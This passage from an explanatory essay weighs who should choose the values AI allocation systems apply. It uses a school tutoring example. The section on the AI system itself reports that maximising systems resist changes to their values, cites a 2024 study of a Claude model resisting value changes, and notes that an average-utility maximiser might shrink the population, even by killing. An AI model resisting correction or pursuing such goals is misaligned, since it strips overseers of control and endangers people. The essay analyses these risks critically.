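Competition may not last, either. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider AI systems that could do every economically valuable task better than people. Because software is easy to copy and a system with more computing power could use it to improve itself further, they expect small advantages to grow until one system dominates the others. Their forecast concerns systems far more capable than one that schedules tutoring, but it gives anyone who relies on variety a reason to protect it with rules about competition and access to computing power.

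### The AI system itself

A very capable AI system might understand a policy's consequences better than any person or panel, and it might have no personal stake. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would rely on that understanding. As Baum describes it, the system could eventually defer to people's actual votes, once they were "grown enough to handle it". The system or its designers would therefore decide when people are ready to govern themselves.

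Growiec and Prettner point out that even a system devoted to human welfare would need specific values for its parameters. Theirs has one for inequality aversion and another for how much the size of the population matters. A simplified version multiplies average utility by

N^ν,

where N is the number of people and ν lies between 0 and 1. At ν = 1 the system maximises total utility, and at ν = 0 it maximises the average. Compare a world of 10 billion people with a utility of 5 each and a world of 5 billion with a utility of 8 each. The system prefers the larger population if ν is above about 0.68 and the smaller one if it is below. With enough power, Growiec and Prettner warn, a system that cared only about the average might try to keep the population small by means ranging from birth control policies to killing.

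They conclude that the system's parameters "will certainly be different" from those of some individuals, and perhaps far from the average person's. But any decision maker's parameters will differ from some individuals', since no single value of e can match the views of people who disagree, so this difference does not show that an AI system would choose worse than a parliament.

The stronger objection is that people might be unable to correct its choice. A system that maximises a function has a reason to resist changes to it, because a version with different values would do worse at maximising the current function. Growiec and Prettner therefore expect values to become permanent by default, and cite a 2024 study in which researchers saw a Claude model resist changes to its values. They want such systems to be corrigible, meaning that they accept corrections but resist harmful ones, which still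 requires somebody to decide which corrections are harmful.

An AI system could still play a smaller part by advising. Anthropic asks existing Claude models for comments on its constitution, and a system could show a panel what each possible social welfare function would do. People would keep the power to accept or reject its proposals. Current models are poorly suited to a larger role because the weights implied by their choices change from one task to another.

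Growiec and Prettner also expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, rather than humanity as a whole, to decide whether to deploy such a system. These people's careers suggest that they are unusually willing to take risks, and competition may make them feel that they have to. In that case, their preferences would override everyone else's.

### Manipulation

Every candidate that relies on society's views is vulnerable to someone tampering with those views. Baum looks for weaknesses in such systems the way a security team looks for holes in a network. He defines manipulation broadly, as any action that changes society's combined values in a direction the actor prefers. He groups the ways of doing this under his three decisions of standing, measurement and aggregation.

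| Target | When building the system | When the system is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Whose views count | Include only allies | Kill rivals |
| How the system learns those views | Ask loaded questions | Force rivals to assimilate |
| How it combines them | Draw voting districts to favour one side | – |

Baum argues that if an AI system learns its values from everyone now alive, people could manipulate it by killing their rivals, because it would treat the survivors' values as society's values. His historical example is the genocide of Indigenous peoples, whose values would have less influence on such a system because fewer people are left to hold them. This would happen even if the code had no errors.

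To illustrate the aggregation row, suppose 60 of 100 parents want an even split of the tutoring and 40 want A to have 80 hours. The school divides the parents into five classes of 20, and each class gets one vote. If two classes contain only supporters of the even split, and the other 20 supporters are spread roughly evenly over the other three, the 40 parents who favour A have a majority in each of those three and win by three votes to two.

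Other manipulations don't involve a bad actor. Baum mentions people who have adapted to poverty by wanting less. If B's family has learned to expect little and asks for only ten hours, a system that gives people what they ask for will count B as fully satisfied. Persuasion also changes people's values, and Baum accepts that some of it is good, including teaching and research in ethics. Designers therefore need a standard for separating good influence from bad, but they can't get it from society's combined values, because the standard affects what those values are.

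Baum noted in 2024 that few AI systems combined the values of a whole society, and that most of those were for research. His evidence of manipulation comes mainly from politics, in familiar forms such as voter suppression, disinformation and sham elections. The risk will grow with the value of what a system distributes. Many more people would have a reason to corrupt a survey that determined who received a scarce drug than one about a chatbot's tone.

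### How the candidates compare

The candidates differ in whether the losers have a reason to accept the decision (legitimacy), whether the decision makers understand its effects (competence), whether people can undo it (reversibility), and how someone with a stake could take control (capture).

| Candidate | Legitimacy | Competence | Reversibility | Route to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weak for people outside the company | Strong on the system, weaker on people's lives | Fast, if the company is willing | Owners' profit |
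| User | Strong for effects on the user alone | Strong on the user's own aims | Easy | Users with more money or faster tools |
| Experts | Weak on values | Strong on consequences | Rival studies can challenge them | Funders and the experts' own politics |
| Elected government | Strong within its borders | Mixed | Elections and new laws | Lobbying, or a hostile majority |
| Citizens' panel | Depends on selection and powers | Depends on time and information | A new panel can reconsider | Whoever picks the members and questions |
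| Competing systems | Weak if people cannot switch | Can test several rules | Easy only for those who can switch | The richest customers or the dominant firm |
| AI system | None without people's consent | Perhaps strong on facts, unproven on values | Possibly none | Whoever trains it |

The ratings are judgements, and they depend on the kind of system. A school can reverse almost any timetabling mistake next term, so it may reasonably value speed and local knowledge. For a system that nobody could later correct, reversibility matters more than anything else in the table, which counts heavily against letting the AI system decide.

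The ratings also differ between the three parts of the task. Experts have a strong claim to estimate the size of B's loss, but a weak claim to choose how much it should count. Developers are well placed to apply a function that somebody else has chosen. The people who lose from a decision should not choose the function alone, but they have the strongest reason to look for mistakes in it.

In existing systems, the power to contest is usually the weakest of the three.

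| System | Who chose the values or weights | Who applies them | What people affected can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | The model, within limits set by businesses and users | Criticise the published rules and send feedback |
| Claude | Anthropic | The model, within limits set by businesses and users | Criticise the published constitution and send feedback |
| US regulation under the 2023 circular | The White House budget office | Federal agencies, if they chose to | Comment on proposed regulations and, in many cases, sue |
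| ARMMAN's calls in *Balancing Act* | Staff | The allocator and health workers | Nothing within the procedure |

In March 2026, OpenAI said it publishes the Model Spec partly because people need to understand how AI is treating them and to "identify, question, and address fairness concerns". Publication makes that easier, but a person who wants to contest a decision also needs the reasons for it and access to someone who can change it.

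How much power that person needs depends on the complaint. If B's father shows that the school's system recorded B's progress incorrectly, the head teacher can correct the figures and rerun the system. If he accepts the figures but thinks B's loss should count for more, rerunning the system will give the same answer, so he needs to reach whoever chose the function.
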